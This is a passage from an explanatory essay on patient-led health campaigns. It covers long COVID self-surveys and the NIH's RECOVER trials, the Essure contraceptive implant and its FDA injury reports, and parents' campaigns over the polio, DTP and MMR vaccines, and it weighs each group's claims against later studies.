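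The survey also had no comparison group of uninfected people, who would probably have recognized a few of the 203 symptoms too. The team asked whether respondents had some of the sleep problems before COVID-19, and 21% of those with insomnia and 34% of those with sleep apnoea said they did.

The survey was much better evidence that the two-week recovery story was wrong for many people, and it showed researchers what to ask about. Medical databases contain only what doctors thought to record. Patients could also describe how their symptoms changed over time, for example that trouble with thinking became more common over the first three months. The team notes that these descriptions depended on memory.

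### How the claims held up

*Centering Patients in Long COVID Research* (Vastag, 2025) quotes an epidemiologist who said patients "have been right all along", which is fair for some of their claims but not all.

The patients who surveyed themselves were early and mostly right about the range of symptoms. Thaweethai, Jolley and colleagues (2023) compared infected and uninfected American adults on 44 symptoms in *Development of a Definition of Postacute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection*. For 37 of those symptoms, the odds were at least 1.5 times as high in the infected group, after adjustment for other differences. These included brain fog, dizziness, palpitations and gut problems, much as the patients had reported in May 2020.

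*Assessment of long COVID symptom burden in patients testing positive for SARS-CoV-2* followed about 500 people who had tested positive at a national pharmacy chain, whether or not they stayed ill. After six months, they averaged 2.2 symptoms each from a list of 30. In the patients' survey, people who had been ill for more than six months averaged 13.8 from a list of 66. The lists and groups differ too much to compare these averages directly, but the survey clearly describes the badly affected, not the typical infected person.

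The patients were right that relapse after exertion mattered. Thaweethai and colleagues gave post-exertional malaise the second-highest weight of the 12 symptoms in their working definition of long COVID, behind only loss of smell or taste. Their evidence was also self-reported but, unlike the patients' survey, included uninfected people for comparison. A small Chinese study, *A retrospective study on the impact of SARS-CoV-2 infection on cardiopulmonary function* (2026), put 42 patients and 31 uninfected people through an exercise test. The patients' peak oxygen use averaged 78% of the predicted level, significantly below the other group's. This shows reduced capacity but doesn't show whether patients got worse two days later. The survey's 89% can't serve as the rate among all long COVID patients, since the worst affected were probably the most likely to join a support group.

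The early prevalence figures were the weakest. Lisa McCorkell, one of the Collaborative's founders, told a committee of the US Congress in April 2021 that "at least 21 percent" of people who caught COVID-19, or over 6.7 million Americans, had prolonged symptoms. Elsewhere in the same testimony, *The Long COVID Experience*, McCorkell (2021) put the share at up to a third. These figures came from other people's research, not from the Collaborative's surveys.

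*Persistence of somatic symptoms after COVID-19 in the Netherlands* (Ballering, van Zon and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had had COVID-19 with matched people who had not, a comparison the early estimates lacked. Three to five months after infection, at least one main symptom had become substantially worse in 21.4% of the infected group, compared with 8.7% of the uninfected group over the same period. The infection probably explains the difference of 12.7 percentage points, or about one infected person in eight. Applying that share to McCorkell's count of US cases would give about 4 million people, not 6.7 million.

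That is still a very large number. The comparison is a little unfair to McCorkell, who counted anyone with symptoms after 28 days, when more people are still recovering. The Dutch study may also have missed some patients, because its list of symptoms left out brain fog and post-exertional malaise. Even so, "at least 21 percent" was too high for a minimum.

### Who counts as a patient

Only 27% of respondents to the large survey had ever tested positive for COVID. Some of the others may have had a different illness, and a definition that requires neither a positive test nor more than 28 days of symptoms will include many people.

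The patients reply that tests were scarce in early 2020 and unreliable when people got them late. A swab test misses about 20% of infections on the third day of symptoms and 66% by day 21. Respondents with a positive swab had taken it a median of 6 days after their symptoms began, compared with 43 days for those with a negative swab. The two groups also reported nearly identical symptoms.

The argument about late testing is strong, but the one about similar symptoms is weaker, since everyone in the survey had joined because of their symptoms. The one exception, loss of smell, also complicates the argument. This characteristic sign of the virus in 2020 affected 61% of those who tested positive and 22% of those who tested negative. Perhaps some of those who tested negative never had COVID-19, or perhaps people who lost their sense of smell knew what it meant and got tested sooner. The survey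 can't show which explanation is right.

Health bodies differ on how long symptoms must last to count as long COVID. The World Health Organization requires more than three months, while Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has used four weeks. *Exploring Online Peer Support Groups for Adults Experiencing Long COVID* defends the four-week threshold because it doesn't exclude people who need care. That seems right for deciding who can see a doctor or claim sick pay, but in a drug trial, a wide definition can hide a real benefit. If a drug helps only one participant in five, the average improvement is a fifth of the improvement in those it helps, and the trial needs roughly 25 times more participants to detect it than if it helped everyone.

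### RECOVER

Health agencies quickly recognised the Collaborative's work. By November 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cited the first survey in its guidance for health workers, and the Collaborative had presented its findings to the World Health Organization. It also contributed to NICE's guideline. In December 2020 Congress gave the NIH $1.15 billion to study the condition, and the NIH used the money for a programme called RECOVER. The patients' campaign was one of several influences, and it's hard to say how much of the money would have come without it.

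The patients had much less influence over how the NIH spent it. In November 2021 the Collaborative published Body Politic's *Open Letter regarding the RECOVER initiative to study Long COVID* (2021), which complained that patients had given advice and could not find out whether anyone had used it. The letter asked for a permanent structure modelled on the one in federal HIV research, where AIDS activists had won committee seats. The Treatment Action Group was among those who signed.

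RECOVER had appointed more than 50 patient representatives by 2024. One of them told MuckRock, in *‘They bungled it’*, that they were there "to check a box". The NIH had also given leadership of RECOVER to teams whose applications did not mention experience with older post-infectious illnesses such as myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS), which, like long COVID, causes relapses after exertion. Most of the early money went to observational research, and treatment trials had to wait until that was well under way. Even so, RECOVER had not produced its promised estimate of prevalence, partly because it struggled to recruit people who had never been infected. Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH's director, said she understood the frustration but that reliable trials had needed this groundwork.

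### The trials

The trial that patients liked least, RECOVER-NEURO, tested brain-training games, a rehabilitation course and mild electrical stimulation of the brain. None worked significantly better than the comparison treatments, according to results published in November 2025. Hannah Davis, the large survey's lead author, had advised the trial as a patient representative and called it one of the worst such experiences in six years. David Knopman, one of the lead investigators, told The Sick Times (*RECOVER’s first round of clinical trials are failing*, 2026) that the evidence for the drugs patients proposed was "either nonexistent or underwhelming".

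Davis was right to expect little from the games, but the drugs that interested patients more have also disappointed so far. In August 2026 RECOVER (2026) announced that Paxlovid, an antiviral, had not improved symptoms in a trial of 959 adults that patient representatives had helped to design. Ivabradine, a heart drug, slowed patients' heart rates but significantly improved their symptoms only when they also got coordinated care, which included salt, compression garments and gentle exercise. In November RECOVER (2026) reported that neither antibody infusions nor coordinated care had helped significantly in a trial of 200 people with a severe heart-rate disorder after COVID-19. This makes the earlier result for coordinated care look less solid.

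Kelley Meister, who took Paxlovid for 25 days in the trial, felt it had started a slow recovery. Meister may be right, but the control group improved at a similar rate. There are still reasons not to give up on antivirals. The control group took ritonavir, one of Paxlovid's two ingredients, which may have some antiviral effect of its own. Also, no established test identifies the patients with lingering virus, who would be most likely to benefit.

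Patients also pressed RECOVER to cancel an exercise trial. Such lobbying could stop researchers from testing a treatment that works for some people. The patients reply that exercise programmes have long harmed people with ME/CFS, and NICE withdrew its support for such programmes in 2021. *Rehabilitation is Not the Enemy* (2026) accepts that the mistrust has understandable causes but argues that rehabilitation covers far more than exercise. RECOVER kept the trial but excluded people with post-exertional malaise from the exercise part. This looks like a sensible compromise, though it means the results will not apply to most of the people who answered the patients' survey.

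In 2024 the NIH launched a second round, RECOVER-TLC, and promised to move faster and give patients more attention. The Sick Times' *RECOVER-TLC announces new Long COVID clinical trials* (2025) put its budget at $300 million, out of $1.8 billion for RECOVER as a whole. Patients and others sent in over 500 treatment suggestions, and the NIH published draft trial plans for comment. Davis calls the new trials a dramatic improvement, but still too conservative.

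The trials have also been slow. The NIH announced three new ones in September 2025, but none had begun recruiting by the time of a meeting in early November 2026, according to Ladyzhets (2026) in *RECOVER-TLC third annual workshop shares updates on Long COVID clinical trials*. Joseph Breen, one of the programme's leaders, explained that the trial of low-dose naltrexone in children and young adults had needed a dissolvable version of the drug for the smallest participants. According to Ladyzhets (2026) in *NIH officials discuss agency’s Long COVID clinical trials, respond to critiques*, the FDA has now cleared that trial and one of a nerve-block procedure, and officials hoped to start enrolling by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Jon Douglas, a patient who has advised RECOVER, has been trying drugs outside the trials, as many people with AIDS did in the 1980s.

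## Women with the Essure implant and the FDA's injury reports

The women who organized over Essure, a birth-control implant, blamed a product, whereas people with AIDS and long COVID were ill because of a virus. The women could therefore sue the manufacturer and ask the FDA to take Essure off the market. They could also report their injuries to the FDA, which received tens of thousands of reports. The reports got the agency's attention, but they were poor evidence of how much harm Essure did.

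### What the trials left unknown

Essure was a contraceptive implant for women who wanted no more children. A doctor passed a small metal coil through the vagina and womb into each fallopian tube. Polyester fibres in the coil inflamed the tube, and over about three months scar tissue grew and blocked it. The woman used other contraception until a test confirmed that both tubes had closed. The usual operation, laparoscopic sterilization, instead closes the tubes through small cuts in the abdomen, normally under general anaesthetic.

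Essure had the advantage of avoiding surgery. By one estimate, surgical sterilization kills about 4 women per 100,000 and causes complications in 1.6% (Type Investigations, 2017). The FDA gave Essure an expedited review, a procedure that grew out of AIDS activism, and approved it in November 2002.

The main trial reported on 439 women, none of whom became pregnant. In 4.6% of them, the coil perforated the tube, came out or ended up in the wrong place. After a year, 9% reported back pain and 3.8% abdominal pain. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have had pain without the implant. The FDA thought it didn't need a comparison group because it already knew how women fared after laparoscopic sterilization.

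Conceptus, which developed Essure, acknowledged that it did not know the long-term risks. The FDA made it follow study participants for five years. The company submitted the results in 2008, but the FDA did not publish them until 2014. They looked good, with 97% of 384 participants "very satisfied". However, the company had been unable to follow 30% of the original group for five years, and these may have included women with complications. The FDA notes that the two early studies gave no precise data beyond five years, though women would normally keep the coils for life.

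### The Facebook group

Angie Firmalino, from Tannersville, New York, had Essure fitted in 2009. She developed heavy bleeding and stabbing pains, and doctors eventually found that one coil had moved into her uterus and the other had lodged in its wall. According to Refinery29 (2016), she started a Facebook group called Essure Problems in 2011 to warn friends and family. It had 130 members that year, about 22,000 by September 2015 and more than 36,000 by early 2018.

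The group could see a pattern that individual doctors could miss. One Washington surgeon estimated that he had fitted hundreds of the devices and said none of his patients had come back with complaints. One member of the group also found the transcript of the 2002 FDA meeting about Essure's approval, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *How Women Got Essure Off the Market*.

In 2012 the group's representatives began asking the FDA for meetings. *Is the FDA Failing Women?* (Kinard and Redberg, 2021) describes how such groups urged members to send reports directly to the FDA. Members suspected that the manufacturer was not passing on all their complaints. In September 2015 the FDA's database held about 6,000 reports on Essure. Freedom of information requests then uncovered two inspection reports, which together mentioned 32,000 complaints that the manufacturer had not submitted as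 injury reports.

That is impressive detective work, but it doesn't mean the manufacturer hid 32,000 injuries. Companies must report deaths and serious injuries, and many complaints concern neither. Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst, has a commercial interest in the subject because she runs Device Events, which sells a service for searching device reports.

### From a hearing to the end of sales

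In September 2015 the FDA asked an advisory panel of outside experts to review Essure. Kinard, who then used the surname Tomes, thought the women's persistence was probably the direct cause of the review. In February 2016 the agency ordered Bayer, which had bought Conceptus in 2013, to compare Essure with laparoscopic sterilization in a new study. The FDA also required a boxed warning, the strongest it issues, about risks including persistent pain and allergic reactions.

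Firmalino's group wanted Essure off the market. In early 2018, five of its managers met Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, according to BuzzFeed News' *These Women Just Met With The FDA Chief*. They showed him surveys of 476 women who had joined the group since the boxed warning. Only 8 said their doctors had told them about the warning, and 442 had never heard of it. These figures are weaker evidence that doctors failed to pass on the warning than they seem, because the women may have had the implant fitted years before the warning existed.

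The managers said that Gottlieb sympathized but wanted to wait for Bayer's study. The study was meant to include 2,800 women, and Bayer had enrolled 136 by the previous October. In April 2018, however, the FDA restricted sales to doctors who agreed to review a risk checklist with each patient, according to the FDA's timeline. Bayer announced in July that it would stop US sales at the end of the year. It had already stopped selling Essure in other countries.

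Bayer called this a business decision and said demand had fallen. The women credited their campaign. Both accounts could be true, since the warnings and publicity probably explain much of the fall in demand. The FDA never ordered a recall, saying it did not want to limit patients' choices. Jeffrey Jensen, a gynaecologist who had consulted for Bayer, though not on Essure, told KQED that women needed an alternative to general anaesthesia and surgery, and that case reports should not decide the matter.

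Many members of the group were also suing Bayer, which faced about 10,600 plaintiffs by October 2017 and settled claims for $1.6 billion in 2020. The group had a fundraising page, and Firmalino's story appears on Drugwatch, a website that helps patients find lawyers. Bayer accused the group's leaders of running a "meritless campaign". The lawsuits gave some members a financial interest in blaming Essure, but the group had pressed the FDA for meetings since 2012, years before most of the litigation.

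### Lawsuits and the report count

The FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure* counts 73,678 reports from November 2002 to the end of 2024. Women with the implant sent most of the reports received between 2013 and 2015. Bayer, the manufacturer, has sent most of them since 2016, and sent 98% in 2024. Many of Bayer's reports came from lawsuits, because a manufacturer must report a serious injury even if it first learns of it from the patient's lawyer.

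The FDA gives the share of reports that cite litigation for each year from 2017. The last column below is calculated from the first two figures.

| Year | Reports | Citing litigation | Not citing litigation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,620 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 750 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,450 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,370 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
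| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 870 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 590 |

Between 2018 and 2019, the total number of reports rose two and a half times, while reports that did not cite litigation fell from about 1,620 to about 750. More than half of all the reports arrived after Bayer stopped selling Essure. Someone who saw only the total might have wrongly concluded that the device had suddenly become more dangerous in the year after sales ended.

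This is stimulated reporting, meaning that the lawsuits changed how many injuries people reported to the FDA and when they reported them. The injuries could still be real. The FDA examined the reports from 2017 and 2018 that mentioned removal of the device. Of these, 80% cited litigation, and the removal dates went back to 2003. A surge of reports can therefore describe operations from many years earlier.

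Publicity had a similar effect before the lawsuits did. According to Kinard and Redberg, the 2015 hearing made doctors more aware of Essure, and they sent in another 5,400 reports. Those reports may have made the count more accurate, because doctors normally underreport injuries. In *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023) examined 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 and found that only three came from hospitals or other facilities that used the device. The group's own reporting drive probably also corrected some of this underreporting.

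Manufacturers can also make the count too low. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of companies that report device injuries in batches. The FDA had said it ended this practice but continued it through exemptions it never made public. About 11% of these reports wrongly listed only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 adverse events.

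### One injury, several reports

During the litigation, Bayer received social media posts in which women described problems with Essure. The FDA let the company list these in monthly spreadsheets instead of filing a separate report on each. Between June 2020 and March 2021, Bayer listed 57,802 events, 91% of which concerned possible removal of the device. Most of the posts that had dates were from 2014 to 2016.

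Suppose a woman described a perforated tube in a comment in 2014, reported it to the FDA in 2015 and sued in 2018. Bayer might then report the injury again because of the lawsuit, and a third time because of the comment. The FDA says such duplicates are hard to find because the posts contain so little information. Of the 115 events involving deaths in the spreadsheets, only three included a date of death.

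Campaigners also sometimes misread the database. In February 2016 Mike Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, announced that it contained 303 reports of fetal deaths linked to Essure, a figure from Kinard's company. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, checked the reports and found that only 16 used the term "fetal death". Two of those were marked as duplicates, and a few others mentioned stillbirth. Most of the 303 described miscarriages or ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, rather than fetal deaths. Those are still serious outcomes for a woman who thought she was sterile.

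### What the comparisons found

The women were right that Essure often led to more surgery. A 2015 cohort study compared 8,048 women in New York State who had Essure with 44,278 who had laparoscopic sterilization. The odds of another operation within a year were about ten times as high with Essure, according to *Comparing options for females seeking permanent contraception in high resource countries* (Gormley, Vickers and colleagues, 2021). For example, if one woman in 500 needed another operation after laparoscopic sterilization, roughly one in 50 would need one after Essure. The study covered procedures up to 2013, before most of the publicity, so alarm about the device can't explain much of the difference.

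Ratios were smaller in other cohorts, including 3.26 after one year and 1.62 after three. Gormley and colleagues judged the studies they reviewed too different to combine, so there is no single best estimate.

A cohort study of about 105,000 women in France found more failed sterilizations and repeat procedures with Essure, but no increase in medical complications except among women with a history of allergies. Bayer and the FDA both cited the study as reassuring. Aileen Gariepy, a gynaecologist then at Yale, replied that "having the procedure fail is a major risk". Gariepy seems right, because a woman who needs a second procedure has lost much of the benefit of avoiding surgery.

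The evidence gives less support to the women's reports of pain. Gariepy and colleagues used records from California's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, and consulted a panel of patients about the analysis. Women who had Essure were less likely than women who had the operation to have insurance claims for pelvic or abdominal pain, according to the Yale Daily News (2022). But the women with Essure were two to three times as likely to need a repeat sterilization, and more likely to have claims for abnormal bleeding within a year. Claims include pain only if a woman sees a doctor who records it, so they would miss women who had stopped seeing doctors.

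### The study the FDA ordered

The campaign to remove Essure from sale made it harder to find out how the device affected women. The study that the FDA ordered in 2016, which Bayer ran, could have settled the question of pain because researchers asked the women about their symptoms. But few women were choosing Essure by then, and once Bayer withdrew the device, the study could no longer reach its enrolment target. Enrolment ended with 340 women in the Essure group and 788 in the comparison group, according to RAPS. *FDA Updates on Essure Postmarketing Study* (Mezher, 2019) reports that the original plan was for 1,400 in each.

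MedTech Dive gives the results as of March 2023:

- 23.9% of the Essure group had had further gynaecological surgery, compared with 7.6% of the laparoscopic group.
- 14.4% had chronic lower abdominal or pelvic pain, compared with 10.2%.
- 21.6% had abnormal bleeding, compared with 20.8%.

The difference in surgery is far too large to be chance, but some of it comes from removals of the device, which only women with Essure could need. The study did not assign women to the two groups at random, and everyone knew which procedure they had had. It began in 2017, when Essure already carried a boxed warning, so some women may have asked for removal out of worry. The FDA's removal figures include those done at the patient's request and those done during other operations. The New York cohort, though older, is therefore better evidence on surgery.

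The difference in pain could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% range from about zero to 8.5 percentage points, and it does not account for the half of participants who had left the study by 2023. The difference in bleeding has almost disappeared since 2020, when 16.3% of the Essure group and 10.2% of the other group reported new or worse bleeding, according to The Hospitalist.

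Sanket Dhruva, a Yale cardiologist who studies device approvals, said that researchers should ideally have randomly assigned 1,000 women to Essure and 1,000 to the operation, then followed them for five years. A trial of that size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in pain as large as the one in Bayer's study. If the FDA had required the trial in 2002, it would also have avoided most of the trouble with publicity.

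*Study to Assess Outcomes in Women*, a registry record, gives the study's completion date as 30 December 2024. The FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers* still gives interim figures for it. The FDA page also gives the final result of another required study, in which 19.5% of women had the device removed within ten years, for any reason. The removal figures from that study include no laparoscopic comparison.

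### Fatigue, hair loss and other general symptoms

Some injuries can clearly be traced to Essure without a cohort study, such as when a surgeon finds a coil outside the fallopian tube. It is much harder to tell whether Essure caused the symptoms that many women reported elsewhere in the body. The FDA's reports to the end of 2024 include 8,772 mentions of headache, 7,246 of fatigue and 5,116 of hair loss.

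Researchers have suggested several ways this could happen. The outer coil contains nickel, which some people are allergic to, and the French finding about women with allergies gives this explanation some support. The fibres were designed to cause inflammation, which might spread. *Care Pathways and Determinants in Essure® Contraceptive Implant Use and Removal* (Tengue, Darlington‐Bernard and colleagues, 2026) reports that French researchers have also found corroded solder and tin particles in tissue around removed devices. Bayer replied that Essure releases less nickel than most nickel-containing devices, and that autoimmune disease is common in women with and without the implant.

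Many women felt better after removal. Only a third of the removal reports from 2017 and 2018 gave an outcome. Among those, symptoms had gone in 43% and partly gone in 45%. Most removals in the earlier reports were hysterectomies, which stop menstrual bleeding whatever caused it. Tengue and colleagues interviewed 17 French women who had had Essure removed, and all said their symptoms began after they received it. The researchers had recruited them through a patient association, so the interviews can't show how common such symptoms are or what causes them. None of these studies rules out a general reaction in some women.

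Amanda Dykeman, one of the group's managers, told BuzzFeed News that after seeing the same symptoms every day for six years, "you know it's the device". But Bayer had sold about 750,000 devices, so if one in twenty users developed lasting fatigue for unrelated reasons, that would be 37,500 women, more than the group's membership. Women who already had a chronic pain condition were also five to six times as likely to report pain after getting Essure, according to *Best practices for evaluating pelvic pain in patients with Essure* (2022). They may have been more sensitive to the device, or their earlier condition may have continued.

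### How members influenced one another

Keisha Carney joined the Facebook group after becoming pregnant despite Essure. Her insurance had lapsed, so she had missed the test that checks whether the tubes have closed. As she read other women's posts, she began to think the device might also explain her hair loss, fatigue and infected teeth. She may have been right about some of these, but her case shows how a group can change what its members believe about symptoms they already have.

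van Gastel, Antheunis and colleagues (2023), in *Social Support Among Women With Potential Essure-Related Complaints*, studied this in a Dutch Facebook group with about 3,800 members. They classified 3,342 written posts from two months in 2018. From their clinical experience, the researchers expected members to urge each other to have the device removed. Instead, they mostly found encouragement and personal stories. Only 74 posts, or 2.2%, advised someone to seek medical care.

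Group members sometimes discouraged each other from seeking medical care. When one woman's pain returned four weeks after surgery and she asked whether to contact the hospital, others told her this was completely normal. The researchers knew of no case in which the group had delayed necessary care, but they had no medical records to check.

The low figure for advice probably understates the group's influence. The group's managers kept a list of recommended surgeons for removal, and 50 posts told someone to use a doctor from it. Another 180 posts offered congratulations, many of them to women who had just received a date for surgery. A woman who read these posts every day might well decide to have her own device removed without anyone telling her to. Requests for removal in the Netherlands had been rising since a television programme about Essure in March 2016, however, so the group was not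 the only influence.

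## Parents' campaigns over vaccine injury

Most American children get several vaccines before they turn two, and many serious childhood conditions first appear at the same age. So parents of a child who fell ill after a vaccination by coincidence will tell much the same story as parents of a child whom the vaccine injured.

Three groups of American parents said vaccines had harmed their children. The first correctly blamed the live polio vaccine for paralysis, and the country switched to a different polio vaccine. The second blamed the old whooping-cough vaccine for brain damage. They were probably wrong about the cause in many cases, but they helped create the system that now compensates people for vaccine injuries. The third wrongly blamed vaccines for autism.

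### The polio vaccine that caused polio

From the 1960s, American doctors mostly used an oral polio vaccine, which contains live but weakened virus. The virus multiplies in the gut and makes the child immune. In rare cases, it mutates back into a dangerous form in the gut, enters the nervous system and paralyses the child or someone in contact with them, according to *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines*. The symptoms match those of ordinary polio.

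By the 1980s ordinary polio had stopped spreading in the United States, so almost every new case came from the vaccine then in use. Stanley Plotkin, who developed the rubella vaccine, puts the number at "10-plus cases a year" in *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress and the Complexities of Public Health*. With about 4 million births a year, that is roughly one case per 400,000 births. Abandoning polio vaccination would have let the disease return, but doctors could instead inject the inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot cause polio.

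In *David Salamone*, John Salamone describes taking his healthy baby son for routine vaccinations in the autumn of 1990. David had a high fever and a rash within 48 hours, and turned out to have polio. His parents thought he might never walk.

Laboratories could help show that the vaccine had caused a particular case of polio by recovering virus from the patient and comparing its genes with those of the vaccine strain. *Vaccine-associated Paralytic Poliomyelitis in Immunodeficient Children, Iran, 1995–2008* describes virus from patients with immune disorders that differed from the vaccine strain by more than 1%, a sign that it had been multiplying in them for a long time. Children born with such disorders have over 3,000 times the usual risk of paralysis from the vaccine. Women who blamed Essure for their fatigue had no comparable test.

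Salamone became president of a group called Informed Parents Against Vaccine-Associated Paralytic Polio. The group asked only for a switch to the safer, injected vaccine and did not oppose vaccination. Officials had reasons to hesitate, since the oral drops are easier to give than injections and better at stopping the virus from spreading. In 1997 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compromised on a mixed schedule, with injections first and drops later. Another nine to 12 people caught polio from the vaccine over the next three years, including at least one child who had received only drops, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *CDC Changes Policy on Polio Vaccine*. In 2000 the CDC moved to injections alone.

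*John Salamone and the Oral Polio Vaccine* (Vaxopedia, 2016) quotes Paul Offit, a paediatrician and vaccine developer, as saying that Salamone "had everything to do, frankly", with the change. That may overstate his role a little, since the oral vaccine had become much harder to defend once ordinary polio disappeared. Experts had known about the risk for decades, but the parents made officials explain why it was acceptable for ten people a year to be paralysed when another vaccine was available.

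### Whooping cough and brain damage

The combined DTP injection included the whole-cell pertussis vaccine, which contained entire killed whooping-cough bacteria. This vaccine often caused fever and occasionally seizures. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary that blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage. Parents who saw it founded Dissatisfied Parents Together.

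Lawsuits multiplied, and some manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The companies wanted protection from lawsuits, while the parents wanted compensation and better monitoring of injuries. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave both sides some of what they wanted. The parents lobbied for the law and helped shape it, though the prospect of a vaccine shortage probably persuaded more members of Congress.

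Twenty years later, the Australian neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage doctors had attributed to vaccination. Eleven had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene that nerve cells need to control their electrical signals. Such mutations cause Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in the first year of life and usually leads to intellectual disability. Fever often sets off the first seizure. The vaccine may therefore have affected when the seizures began, but these children would have developed the disease anyway.

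*Identification of SCN1A and PCDH19 Mutations in Chinese Children with Dravet Syndrome* found that 8 of 18 children with the syndrome had seizures after a vaccination. Among children in general, about 6 to 9 per 100,000 have a seizure with fever after the DTP vaccine. A parent who saw a healthy baby have a first seizure hours after an injection had good reason to suspect the injection, and no doctor in 1982 could have tested for the mutations linked to the syndrome.

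Berkovic's 14 patients can't account for every child whose parents blamed the vaccine. A larger Dutch study, *Prevalence of SCN1A-Related Dravet Syndrome among Children Reported with Seizures following Vaccination* (Verbeek, van der Maas and colleagues, 2013), started from safety reports, which is a good use for them. It reviewed 1,269 children and followed up those whose symptoms could fit Dravet syndrome.

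The parents were right that the vaccine caused more fevers and seizures than necessary. During the 1990s the United States replaced it with an acellular vaccine, which contains only a few purified parts of the bacterium. The new vaccine has milder side effects, but its protection wears off sooner. In Britain, where a similar scare began in the 1970s, the share of children vaccinated against whooping cough fell from about 80% to about 30%, and large epidemics followed.

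### What the 1986 Act built

The Act set up a no-fault compensation programme, so families do not have to show that a manufacturer or doctor did anything wrong. A tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the programme. The Act led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database of spontaneous reports that anyone can add to. The Act also gave injured families a formal role on the nine-seat commission that advises the programme. At least two seats must go to legal representatives of children injured or killed by a vaccine, and another to a lawyer who represents such families (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

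A claim can succeed in two ways:

1. The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine, with a period in which the first symptom must appear. For example, a certain kind of brain injury counts if it starts within three days of a pertussis vaccine. If a child's case fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and pays unless someone proves another cause.
2. If the case does not fit, the family must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. A special master, who acts as the judge in what people call the vaccine court, decides. The family needs a medical theory, evidence that it applies to this child, and symptoms that began when the theory says they should. They don't need a published study, and close calls go to the family.

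A payment does not establish that a vaccine causes an injury in general. According to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, which runs the programme, about 60% of awards are settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible. By August 2026 the programme had compensated 158 of 310 claims over the oral polio vaccine, which certainly can paralyse people, and 1,274 of 3,986 claims over DTP. The figures don't separate the DTP claims by type of injury, but some of the money probably went to families whose children had Dravet syndrome.

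I think no-fault schemes are right in principle to pay families while the science is uncertain, because a family with a severely disabled child needs money sooner than researchers can supply an answer. This judgement belongs to legislators, and Congress made it openly. However, people may take the payments as proof that vaccines caused the injuries.

The compensation totals can also be misread. For claims filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA counts 11,050 awards and about 5.65 billion doses. It describes this as roughly one award per million doses, but the figures work out to about two. Neither rate measures how often vaccines cause injury, because some families receive money for injuries that the vaccine did not cause, and some injured people never claim.

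### The autism claim

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. He had not disclosed that a lawyer preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers was paying him. The journal retracted the study in 2010.

A second theory concerned thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in several other childhood vaccines. In 1999 US officials calculated that some babies might receive more mercury from their vaccines than one federal guideline allowed. The guideline was for a different mercury compound, which stays in the body longer, and nobody had shown that thimerosal harmed children. In July that year the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as a precaution. By 2001 the routine childhood vaccines, apart from some flu vaccines,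 contained none or only traces.

Officials meant the removal of the mercury-based preservative from childhood vaccines to reassure parents, but many took it as an admission of harm. Some parents of autistic children founded SafeMinds, a group that campaigned against mercury in medicine. In 2001 several of its members published a paper arguing that autism was a form of mercury poisoning. They had read a great deal of toxicology, much as the AIDS activists had read virology. Researchers often tested the AIDS activists' suggestions in trials, and they tested the mercury theory too, but the results contradicted it.

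Denmark stopped using thimerosal in 1992, so researchers could compare children vaccinated before and after the change. Hviid and colleagues (2003), in *Association Between Thimerosal-Containing Vaccine and Autism*, followed 467,450 children and found that the autism rate among those who had received thimerosal was 0.85 times the rate among the others (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.20). Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children to study the MMR vaccine and found that the autism rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). In California, autism diagnoses continued to rise after thimerosal was removed from routine vaccines.

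Vaccines and thimerosal do not cause autism. The best scientific objection is that a large study could miss an effect on a small group, such as children who lose skills they once had. If a vaccine doubled the rate of a type of autism that makes up one case in 20, the overall rate would rise by only 5%. The thimerosal study could not have ruled out an increase that small, though the MMR study probably could, because its confidence interval ends at a 2% increase. But nobody has produced good evidence of an effect on a small group, and people could use the same objection to defend a claim that any common product causes any common illness.

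### The test cases

Families filed 215 claims of all kinds with the compensation programme in the 2001 financial year and 2,592 in 2003. They eventually filed more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism or a similar disorder. The court let the families' lawyers present their general evidence through test cases, and the lawyers chose six. In three, they argued that MMR and thimerosal together caused autism, and in the other three that thimerosal alone did.

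The families lost all six cases. The court decided the first three in February 2009, and one of the families' lawyers said those were considered among the strongest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No evidence of autism-vaccine link, court rules*. The court ruled on the thimerosal cases in March 2010, and those families did not seek review, according to the United States Court of Federal Claims' *Miller v. HHS*.

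In *King v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, Special Master Hastings (2010) called the thimerosal claim "not a close case" and said he would have reached the same result if he had ignored the population studies. The families' main medical expert had testified only that the theory was possible. None of their experts could say when the first symptoms of autism should appear if thimerosal had contributed to it, so no child's history could count against the theory.

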